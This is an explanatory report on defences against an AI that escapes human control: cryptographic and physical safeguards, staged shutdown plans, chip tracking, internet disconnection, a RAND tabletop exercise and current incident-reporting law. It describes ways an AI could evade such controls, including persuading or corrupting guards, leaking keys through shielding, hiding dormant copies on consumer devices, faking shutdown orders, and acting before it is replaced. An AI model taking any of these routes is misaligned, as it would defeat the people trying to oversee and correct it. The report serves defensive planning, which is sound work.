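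RAND illustrates the proposal with a story in which Alice sends Bob a message and an AI named AIvan tries to read it. If AIvan can find stored keys, Alice and Bob move their keys offline. As AIvan gains further powers, up to inventing new physics, Alice and Bob add shielding against radio signals, switch to ciphers designed to withstand quantum computers, and finally use a one-time pad.

Most ciphers rely on the cost of computing. An ordinary computer that tries every possible key of *n* bits, erasing at least one bit of memory per key, has to spend at least

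*E* = 2^*n* · *kT* ln 2

where *k* is Boltzmann's constant and *T* is the temperature. For a 256-bit key at room temperature, that is about 3 × 10⁵⁶ joules, the Sun's entire output for nearly 30 billion trillion years. A quantum computer could avoid this energy limit but would still need about 2¹²⁸ steps. However, nobody has proved that these ciphers have no shortcut, and a superintelligence might find one.

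A one-time pad has no shortcut to find. Alice and Bob share a random key *K* as long as the message *M*, and Alice sends

*C* = *M* ⊕ *K*

where ⊕ compares the two bit by bit and gives 0 if they match and 1 if they differ. Every message of that length would produce the same *C* under some key, and all keys are equally likely, so AIvan learns only the length. The proof assumes that the key is truly random, that nobody else sees it and that Alice never reuses it. If she does, AIvan can combine the two ciphertexts so that the key cancels out, which may reveal both messages. The pad also doesn't stop AIvan from changing a message. If AIvan guesses the wording of an order, it can flip the right bits to turn it into a different order, so people who send shutdown orders this way also need a means of proving who sent them.

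Vermeer and Heitzenrater need mathematical limits to hold back an AI only on problems that a defender chooses. The defender can choose one on which an almost correct answer is useless, such as finding a cryptographic key, which fails if a single bit is wrong. Some writers raise good objections to the idea that such limits will keep AI weak in general. *Complexity no Bar to AI* argues that the difficulty of some computations does not make AI weak, partly because a small advantage in intelligence can bring a large advantage in results. *10 quick takes about AGI* points out that the theory behind these limits mainly concerns methods that solve every case of a problem exactly, while an AI planning delivery routes needs only a good route, not the best one.

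### Three safeguards and the people they depend on

Gruetzemacher calls Vermeer and Heitzenrater's work foundational to his own. He wants experts to list every scenario in which people could not regain control of an AI, then redesign the affected systems until regaining control would be possible, though extremely costly. He calls this resilience to "impossible" scenarios. His examples include authorisation for robots and manual shutdown for power plants. Removing remote access from control systems follows the same reasoning.

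| Safeguard | Limit it relies on | What people still have to do |
|---|---|---|
| Robots stop unless their hardware receives regular authorisation | Forging a digital signature takes too much computing | Guard the signing key, refuse to sign for suspect robots, and keep control of the factories |
| Staff can shut down a power plant by hand | Software cannot move a switch that has no motor | Stay on site, recognise a genuine order, and practise |
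| A control system has no remote connection | A command needs a physical path | Keep out modems, laptops and USB sticks, and check every update |

The robots would work much like Petrie's licensed chips. A large quantum computer could forge the signatures most widely used today, so manufacturers would need newer kinds. The limit applies only to robots that contain the circuit, so an AI that could get someone to remove the circuit, or that ran its own factory, would not need to forge a signature.

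Gruetzemacher wants power plants to have a rapid shutdown that nobody can block through software alone, and a restart that requires two people with physical credentials. These measures should stop an AI from keeping a plant running against its operators' wishes. But the AI could send the operators a convincing false order to shut down, and the restart procedure would then prolong the resulting blackout.

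Operators of a disconnected control system may still want its readings. They can use an optical fibre with only a transmitter at the plant's end and only a receiver at the other, which lets data out and physically prevents commands from coming in through the fibre. Malware can still arrive by other routes. Stuxnet, which damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges around 2010, reached machines with no internet connection, probably because someone carried it in on a USB stick. A plant's security therefore depends on its staff as well as on the disconnection.

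Shielding against radio signals also blocks some leaks better than others. The most data that a noisy channel can carry, in bits per second, is

*R* = *B* log₂(1 + *S*/*N*)

where *B* is the bandwidth in hertz, *S* the power of the signal and *N* that of the noise. Suppose an AI made its own circuits emit a signal with a bandwidth of 1 MHz, and a receiver outside would pick it up at 1,000 times the noise if there were no shield. It could carry about 10 million bits per second. The 80 decibels of the US military standard would cut the signal's power by a factor of 100 million, leaving at most about 14 bits per second. At that rate, copying out a 2-terabyte model would take 35,000 years, but a 256-bit key would take 18 seconds. A shield could therefore keep a model in and still let a password out.

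### Persuasion and insiders

Vermeer and Heitzenrater call people "side channels", ways to get around a protocol without breaking its mathematics. In the early 2000s, the AI-safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky played an AI trying to talk a human guard into releasing it, and persuaded some guards but not others. Vermeer and Heitzenrater recommend requiring several people to agree, and splitting a secret so that no one person holds all of it.

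A secret number *s* can be split between two people using a straight line:

*f*(*x*) = *s* + *ax*

The number *a* is random, and each person receives one point on the line. Two points determine the line and reveal *s*, but one point is consistent with every possible *s*. Real systems use arithmetic on a fixed set of whole numbers, which makes every value equally likely. An AI that has corrupted one of the two people therefore learns nothing about the secret, however intelligent it is.

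Requiring more people also makes an attempt riskier for the AI. Suppose it needs the help of three guards, each guard has a 20% chance of agreeing, and half of those who refuse report it. If it approaches all three, it succeeds 0.8% of the time, and at least one guard reports it 78% of the time. An AI that tried 1,000 such sites would almost certainly succeed at at least one. If it tried them one after another, it would need about 125 attempts on average, and guards at about 98 sites would have reported it by then.

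These invented numbers apply only if the guards act independently, which is as doubtful here as it was for Guillotine's administrators. An AI could also approach all the sites at once, so that the reports would come too late. Reports help only if someone acts on them in time, which did not happen before the Hugging Face breach.

### Old equipment and missed gaps

Many power stations, waterworks and factories run on controllers that their owners expect to keep for decades. If a typical controller lasts 25 years and owners replace it only when it wears out, about a fifth will be new after five years, and an AI could attack through the rest. Replacing them sooner would cost more and require shutting plants down. A ten-year hardening programme would also be of little use if a superintelligence arrived within three years.

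Defenders also have to find the gaps, and an attacker may need only one. Gruetzemacher admits that his list of scenarios would probably never be finished and that it is unclear which organisation could manage it. He would begin with the gaps that are easiest to close. This is sensible because a gap at one waterworks does not give an AI control of a country. But an AI could do terrible harm without controlling everything, for example by killing a small share of the population and threatening the rest.

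Some attacks, such as an engineered disease, would bypass the hardened equipment altogether. Gruetzemacher therefore wants governments to monitor the equipment used to make such diseases, though he concedes that regulation is politically harder than security engineering. Even perfect ciphers and switches would not protect people from a weapon that nobody has thought of yet. He adds that many of these measures may have limited effect unless countries around the world adopt them.

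### Making a pulse or a shutdown survivable

Gruetzemacher's other form of resilience is protection from people's own emergency measures. Cutting the power to stop an AI would also cut it to hospitals and water pumps, and a nuclear electromagnetic pulse may damage equipment as well. Shielding and surge protectors are most clearly useful for keeping essential services working through a pulse, whether it comes from an enemy or a country's own government.

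Most of what people would need in an emergency has little to do with shielding:

| Measure | Nuclear pulse | Ordered power cut | AI attack through software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shielding and surge protectors | Helps | No help | No help |
| Backup generators and stored fuel | Help if protected from the pulse | Help | Help if the AI cannot reach their controls |
| Stocks of food and medicine | Help | Help | Help |
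| Staff who can run equipment by hand | Help if the equipment survives | Help if there is backup power | Help |

A government with a limited budget should therefore probably buy fuel, food and medicine first, then protect the generators and radios essential to emergency services. Protecting hospitals and waterworks individually, instead of the whole grid, also avoids keeping the AI's data centres powered. A hospital with its own hardened generator can stay open while the grid is down.

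Gruetzemacher considers food the easiest place to start, because researchers have already studied how to feed people after a catastrophe. No state has acted on that work, he writes, even though one model he cites shows how fragile the food trade is. He also lists medical supplies and, in cold countries in winter, natural gas. In the United States, the Department of Homeland Security is responsible for this kind of resilience, but the public cannot tell whether its plans would work if infrastructure were lost nationwide.

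These preparations could change a decision. If *p* is the probability that an AI will cause a loss *L* unless officials act, and their measure prevents it at a cost *C*, acting is worthwhile when

*p* > *C* / *L*

Suppose a regional power cut would cost $500 billion and the AI would otherwise do $5 trillion of damage. Officials should act if they think the danger is more than 10% likely. If stockpiles and backup power reduced the cost of the power cut to $100 billion, they should act above 2%. They could then act earlier, when an AI had made fewer copies of itself. They would also act on more false alarms, though each would do less harm.

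The calculation is purely financial. Gruetzemacher takes a broader test from *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates* (Predd, Baker and colleagues, 2026): whether meaningful human agency is preserved as AI advances. A recovery that restored the power supply but concentrated political power in a few hands would fail this test.

### Would hardening deter an AI?

Gruetzemacher claims that both forms of resilience would deter an AI from attempting a takeover. Hardened systems would make success less certain. A well-prepared society could also threaten a drastic shutdown more credibly, because people could bear the consequences.

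A simple model shows what this requires. Let *P* be the AI's chance of success, and let *V* stand for how much it values each outcome. An AI that weighs the outcomes in this way would attempt a takeover if

*P* · *V*(success) + (1 − *P*) · *V*(failure) > *V*(waiting)

A superintelligence that values success at 1, failure at 0 and waiting at 0.2 would act if its chance of success, *P*, were 50%, but not if it were 10%. Hardening that reduced *P* from 50% to 10% would therefore deter it.

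An AI that expects its developer to replace it next month may see waiting as no better than failure, in which case any chance of success would be enough for it to act. Gruetzemacher himself notes that systems which know they will soon be replaced may take significant risks. A hardening programme that takes years could also encourage an AI to act before the work is complete. A system that follows a badly specified goal without weighing its chances would not be deterred at all. Gruetzemacher's claim about deterrence is plausible for an AI that plans ahead and has something to lose, but he reports no experiment that tests it.

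Publishing the defences so that an AI knows about them would also give it more time to look for flaws. This matters more for guard rosters and shutdown plans than for safeguards that rest on physical limits. Knowing exactly how a one-time pad works, for example, does not help anyone read the message.

### Resilience in national strategy

RAND researchers have since made a case for resilience that depends less on an AI attempting a takeover. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) draw on the Cold War, when a nuclear force that could ride out a first strike did not have to fire at the first warning, which made a crisis less dangerous. They want the United States to make its AI ecosystem more resilient and develop counters to rivals' AI-enabled weapons, so that it can avoid disaster without having to win or slow the race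 to advanced AI.

Hardening infrastructure is nearly the opposite of the proposal by Hendrycks and colleagues to keep AI projects easy to sabotage. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, a RAND commentary, objects that the threat behind their proposal is not credible, because neither side could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. But data centres built to survive an attack would also be harder to shut down, so a government that followed Gruetzemacher's advice as well as Frelinger and Mueller's would need to build shutdown controls into the sites it protected.

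In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, Jackson (2026) expects more ordinary trouble, which he calls "normal AI accidents". He adapts the term from the sociologist Charles Perrow, who argued that some failures are inevitable in complex, tightly connected systems. A country's success would then depend on how much it gains from AI after subtracting its losses from accidents. Suppose one country gains 100 units a year from AI and loses 40 to accidents, while another starts three years later with the same gains but loses only 20. The second country catches up in year 12 and is ahead from then on.

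Jackson compares the work to civil defence and to preparations for terrorism after 2001, in which individuals, companies and local governments all had a part. Much of it would be useful even if no superintelligence ever appeared. RAND's *Planning and Preparedness* describes such spending as "no regret" investment and stresses that the tools have to exist long before the crisis. Backup power for a hospital fits that description well, but replacing every controller in a power grid to stop a superintelligence fits it less well, because it is expensive and much of the benefit depends on that one threat.

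Hardening could also make people careless. If it halved the chance that an escaped AI caused a catastrophe, but developers took more risks and three times as many AIs escaped, the expected number of catastrophes would rise by half. Gruetzemacher worries that governments will harden their systems only enough to stop human attackers and assume that this will also stop an AI. He wants them to plan for an adversarial AI from the start. Operators could begin by letting a capable AI attack a copy of a control system in an isolated laboratory, though a defence that stopped today's models might still fail against a superintelligence.

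## Emergency plans for an AI outside human control

Hardening may limit what an escaped AI can damage, but somebody still has to stop the AI. Officials would have to decide what to switch off, in what order and on whose authority. In Gruetzemacher's proposed plan, these decisions depend first on whether the AI is working against the officials.

### Circuit-breakers and escalation

An accidental loss of control might begin when AI systems at several companies react to one another faster than people can follow, much as trading programs do in a stock-market flash crash. For such accidents, Gruetzemacher recommends fail-safe circuit-breakers that operators set up in advance and that trip automatically. Stock exchanges already halt trading when prices fall too fast, and nuclear reactors shut down when a reading leaves its safe range. People investigate afterwards and reset the system.

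He recommends escalating in steps against an adversary. Officials would order each step deliberately, with more senior people approving the harsher ones, and would keep each step in force until they had verified that the threat was gone.

Circuit-breakers work less well for another of his accidental cases, which he calls slow capture. Over many years, a society hands over so much work to AI that people lose the skills to manage without it. No sudden change would trip a breaker, and an automatic cut-off would do great harm because nobody could take over the work.

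Officials may also not know at first which kind of incident they face, and Gruetzemacher acknowledges that he does not explain how they would find out. If they mistake an adversary for an accident, they may switch it back on, while the opposite mistake keeps useful systems off for longer than necessary. The second mistake is easier to correct, at least while the shutdown is small.

### Three classes of response

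Gruetzemacher sorts the measures into three classes by how much infrastructure they disrupt.

| Class | Scale | Against an accident | Against an adversarial AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | One data centre at most | Automatic kill switches, closed test environments, human approval of important steps | Closer monitoring, isolation of the system, a second AI to counter it |
| 1 | Restrictions on important infrastructure | Shutdowns ordered by regulators, division of national networks, emergency control of computing | Network shutdowns, closure of computing clusters, a joint international response |
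| 2 | Widespread emergency shutdown | Simultaneous shutdowns in several countries, separation of cross-border infrastructure | Shutdown of power and industrial production |

Suppose a developer discovers that one of its models has copied itself to rented servers in another company's data centre. At Class 0, the two companies would isolate the servers and search for further copies. Gruetzemacher describes a short period at this stage when a capable AI has escaped but still depends on a few computers that people can identify.

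If the AI started in one data centre and the number it occupied doubled every six hours, it would be in 16 after one day and 256 after two. These figures are invented, but Gruetzemacher also expects a sudden jump, because an AI that has spread beyond one data centre is unlikely to stop at two or three. Officials would then need Class 1 measures. They would have to close clusters belonging to many companies, probably in several countries, and cut network links between them.

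Class 1 works only if the AI depends on infrastructure that the authorities can reach. If it had moved to home computers and taken over factories, the authorities might have only Class 2 left. Gruetzemacher would reserve Class 2 for an imminent threat to human control of the world, because a general power cut could disrupt food, water and medical care for billions of people. He wants extremely reliable verification and approval at the highest political level, but admits that the verification may not come quickly.

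Moving up one class at a time is therefore dangerous against an AI that spreads quickly. If each approval took a day, the AI would already be in 16 data centres by the time officials authorised closing one. They could save time by agreeing beforehand who may order each measure. Gruetzemacher thinks companies and regulators could install circuit-breakers now with fairly little political difficulty, whereas governments would need national-security rules for the harsher steps.

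He generally opposes automatic triggers for Class 2 because a false alarm would be catastrophic, but suggests that a trigger with an extreme threshold might help when people can no longer carry out the response themselves. However, an enemy could fake the conditions that set off such a trigger and cause a national blackout without attacking any power stations.

He suggests moving up to the next class of measures when the damage from the incident reaches roughly the damage that those measures would do. If officials counted only damage already done, they would act too late against a growing threat, so they should count the harm that a shutdown could still prevent.

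### Removing the threat before restoring power

Gruetzemacher wants the threat removed before containment is lifted, because dormant copies could restart the emergency. He imagines an AI that has hidden parts of itself on many consumer devices, and a small program that monitors the news. When governments lifted their restrictions, the program would restart the AI. The AI might run very slowly, but it would know why its first attempt had failed. OpenAI had a milder version of this problem before the Hugging Face breach, when it let testing resume without fully closing the agents' escape route.

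Gruetzemacher suggests restarting machines in a restricted "safe mode" to check them. The surest method would be to leave the networks disconnected indefinitely or replace the hardware, but he doubts that governments would do so unless the damage was already close to existential. The AI might stay quiet for months, and the pressure to reconnect would grow every day.

### Finding and closing the data centres

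*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) lists what governments would need to find and stop dangerous AI systems. Its three authors work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that expects AI development on its present course to end in catastrophe. They want governments to be able to halt work on the most advanced AI as well as stop a single rogue system. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) calls the necessary technology, laws and institutions an "Off Switch", and argues that even people who see no need for a halt should want the ability to order one.

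Barnett and colleagues rate how ready each measure is. "High" means no technological hurdle remains, and "low" means no working prototype exists.

| Measure | Readiness in 2025 |
|---|---|
| Track shipments of AI chips | High |
| Inspect data centres regularly | High |
| Monitor or restrict chips at the data centre | High |
| Limit the public release of dangerous models | High |
| Move AI chips into a few registered data centres | Medium |
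| Protect model weights from theft | Medium |
| Build chips that report their location | Low |
| Build limits on use into chips | Low |
| Monitor or restrict home computers | Low |

They describe these ratings as preliminary. The measures rated "high" mostly need laws, inspectors and cooperation between countries, which may be harder to obtain than a new circuit.

Proponents want international tracking of chips to begin soon, and cite a forecast that the world's AI computing power will grow tenfold in two years. If governments tracked every new chip from the start of that period, untracked chips would provide only a tenth of the world's AI computing power by the end. But that tenth would equal all the AI computing power that existed when tracking began, which is plenty for a rogue AI to hide in.

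Barnett and colleagues suggest slowing the spread of a rogue AI with strict identity checks on services it might use, such as cloud computing, online finance and freelance-work websites. Companies could look for security flaws before an AI exploited them, and governments could urge the public not to help it. These measures would also work against some human criminals, so they are worth having even if no AI escapes.

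Barnett and colleagues think an AI that runs only in data centres would be relatively easy to shut down. Once it has spread to personal computers, finding every copy could be effectively impossible, and it is unclear whether any technical means could shut it down. They suggest research into switching off parts of the power grid, cyberweapons and electromagnetic pulses, though electromagnetic pulses look unpromising in light of Vermeer's analysis.

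The difficulty grows quickly with the number of copies. If investigators have a probability *q* of finding each copy, and the searches are independent, the chance that they find all *N* is

*q*^*N*

If responders had a 99% chance of finding each copy of the AI, they would find every copy 37% of the time if there were 100, and about 0.004% of the time if there were 1,000.

However, a large model cannot easily hide this way, because many home computers would have to share the work over slow connections. That would restrict the AI as long as capable models stayed large. Barnett and colleagues expect that better algorithms could reduce the computing power dangerous AI needs, and governments might then have to monitor consumer machines as well.

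They acknowledge that their measures would greatly expand international authority over AI. In Barnett and Scher's comparison of strategies, a global halt carries a low risk of war, misuse and loss of control, but a medium risk of locking in a harmful political order. Barnett and colleagues also think governments may not take the danger seriously until there is an emergency, when it would be too late to build the inspection system needed to deal with it.

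### Shutting down the internet

If officials could not find the AI's computers, they might try to stop the machines from communicating. Vermeer examined three ways to shut down the internet: interfering with how networks direct traffic to one another, disabling the system that turns website names into numerical addresses, and physically disconnecting cables and exchange points.

The first would require the United States to take control of nearly all the largest network companies at once, including many abroad. It would also fail if the AI found other routes, which Vermeer thinks a very capable AI might well do.

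Disabling the address system looks more politically feasible, because the organisations that run its central servers are in the United States and allied countries. But people rely on website names much more than software does. An AI could store the numerical addresses it needed and keep operating, while hospitals and banks lost contact with their suppliers.

Physical disconnection would be harder for an AI to get around. The internet has more than 1,000 exchange points, and more than 600 undersea cables are in use or planned, along with satellites and private links. Vermeer thinks complete disconnection would be impossible in the time available. Disabling the busiest connections could slow an AI's spread. Gruetzemacher agrees that a partial shutdown would cause some disruption, but he expects the AI to keep spreading.

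Even a successful internet shutdown would leave every existing copy of the AI running. Teams would have to remove those copies while coordinating without the internet. The shutdown could also disrupt industrial controls, payments, traffic systems and the armed forces. The harm would depend on how long the shutdown lasted and how well people had prepared.

### Using AI against AI

Vermeer also considers releasing other AI programs against a rogue one. "Digital vermin" would copy themselves onto the same computers and use up processing power, leaving less for the rogue AI. A "hunter/killer" AI would search for copies of the rogue AI and remove them.

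Both would need to be very good at breaking into computers. Vermeer assumes that people could build this ability in, since the rogue AI would presumably have it already. It is less certain that digital vermin could adapt quickly enough to survive against a more intelligent opponent. He would like them to have an off switch for after the crisis, but the rogue AI might find the switch and use it first. They would also slow every other program on the computers they occupied, some of which might be controlling a water supply.

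A hunter/killer AI would have to be powerful enough to defeat a rogue AI and still obey people. Vermeer suspects that these requirements conflict, because the restrictions that keep it obedient could make it lose. If its makers relaxed those restrictions, they might create a second rogue AI. The hunter/killer AI would have one advantage: its owners could give it whole data centres, while the rogue AI would have to steal computing power from scattered machines.

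Vermeer thinks AI tools are more likely to work than a pulse or an internet shutdown, but calls them highly speculative. Nobody has shown that such a tool can defeat a capable AI that is trying to survive.

Proposals also differ on which measures to use first. In Vermeer's example of a layered response, officials release the AI tools first and restrict the internet afterwards. Gruetzemacher would cut off the AI's infrastructure first, because that works faster, and then use hunter/killer programs to remove what remains. But if the networks are down, the programs cannot travel over them, so officials would have to reconnect the networks one section at a time or have staff carry the programs to each site.

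### RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise

In 2025, RAND tested how experienced people would respond to such a crisis. Smith and colleagues ran the same two-hour exercise four times over two months, beginning in the spring. Participants played the president's advisers and needed no preparation.

At the start of the story, a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots, water and power had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knew who was responsible. A week later, the advisers learned that AI agents outside anyone's control had carried it out. The agents had spread around the world and were taking over factories. They did not communicate, and their motives were unknown.

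| Run | Current or former senior officials | Other government staff | RAND and other analysts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 12 |
| 2 | 3 | 0 | 10 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 11 |
| 4 | 3 | 8 | 0 |

Analysts therefore filled 33 of the 50 places, and only the fourth group consisted entirely of people with government experience. The officials came from departments including Defense, State, Treasury and Commerce, and from the intelligence agencies.

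The participants wanted to deter China from moving against Taiwan if China was to blame, but they wanted its help to lock down networks if a rogue AI was responsible. They did not think the United States could do both. They found some measures that made sense in either case, such as isolating data centres that might be compromised and strengthening the defences of important infrastructure.

Participants also didn't know which machines were most at risk, whether anyone could shut them down selectively, or how much harm a shutdown would do. They wanted a list of infrastructure to unplug, but had only the government's broad categories of critical infrastructure to start from. Their ideas for attacking the AI ranged from isolating one data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons.

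Two groups discussed what to tell the public and disagreed about whether civilians should destroy dangerous robots. Some participants saw this as civil defence, but others feared that people would wreck equipment needed to end the crisis. One group realised that the AI might have compromised the telephones and networks they would use to coordinate any plan.

The exercise is useful evidence of what decision-makers would ask for. If people who have held these jobs do not know which systems to switch off, a well-rehearsed public plan probably does not exist, although participants could not have discussed a secret one. The exercise is much weaker evidence about whether a response would succeed, because nobody had to carry out an order. Many participants thought an effective response might be nearly impossible, but RAND had written a scenario in which the AI was already everywhere. RAND staff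 also ran the sessions, picked out the main findings from the notes, and made small changes to the scenario between runs.

Smith and colleagues plan further runs in which players might have better tools for identifying the attacker. Comparing those runs with the first four could show whether faster identification changes the advice, but not how quickly a real data centre would shut down.

Another RAND team had already recommended some of what the players wanted. In *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) found no clear threshold at which a loss of control should trigger an emergency response. They recommended that developers write down who must act when danger increases, train staff in regular exercises, and prepare fast, flexible containment measures. They asked governments to agree on a definition and warning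 signs, track computing resources, consider compulsory incident reports, and protect employees who raise concerns. Gruetzemacher's classes help define a threshold, but he admits that the boundaries between them are unclear, so officials would still need to agree on figures.

### What the law requires

Laws on advanced AI deal more with reporting an incident than with stopping one. In the European Union, developers of the most capable general-purpose models must assess and reduce serious risks, including loss of control, according to ASIS International's *Requirements General Purpose AI Providers*. Companies can show that they comply by signing the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). Signatories must report a serious incident within 2 to 15 days, depending on severity, and send updates every four weeks until they have resolved it, according to the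 Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025). Two days is reasonable for an investigation, but an AI that can copy itself in 27 minutes could do so more than 100 times in that time.

Under *Article 93* of the EU's AI Act, the European Commission may also ask a developer to reduce a serious risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* describes the last three as the most extreme options and notes that officials may hold talks with the developer first. *Article 93* has applied since 2 August 2026.

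A developer that takes a model off the market could still run it internally, and the breaches of 2026 mostly happened during tests and training. The Commission might be able to demand a shutdown as a way of reducing the risk, but the article does not require developers to build or test a shutdown mechanism in advance.

The Future Society, an AI policy non-profit, lists the EU, California and New York as places that require incident reports. The list is undated, omits Illinois and may miss recent laws. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act sets a 72-hour limit but does not take effect until January 2027. The Future Society objects that "reporting is not response" and says the United States has no federal plan for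 an AI that crosses a dangerous threshold.

The White House accord of 29 September 2026 does not fill this gap because it is voluntary. Six technology companies promised internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, the Associated Press reported. An auditor could ask to see a data centre disconnected, but the accord does not legally require a company to demonstrate it.

According to *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025), China's national emergency plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes, cyberattacks and epidemics. The listing may determine which officials take charge, but it does not show that they could stop a model.

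None of these reporting duties, market powers or voluntary promises requires a tested physical shutdown. Evidence on how much legal measures reduce the danger is also so thin that Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar (2026), in *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI*, surveyed 24 American experts to find the most promising ones.

In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill that would have required developers of the largest AI models to be able to promptly shut down every copy they controlled. The requirement would not have covered copies that had escaped. Governor Newsom vetoed the bill, arguing that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security. Unlike the bill, his 2026 proposal would have independent bodies regularly test whether the shutdown procedures work.
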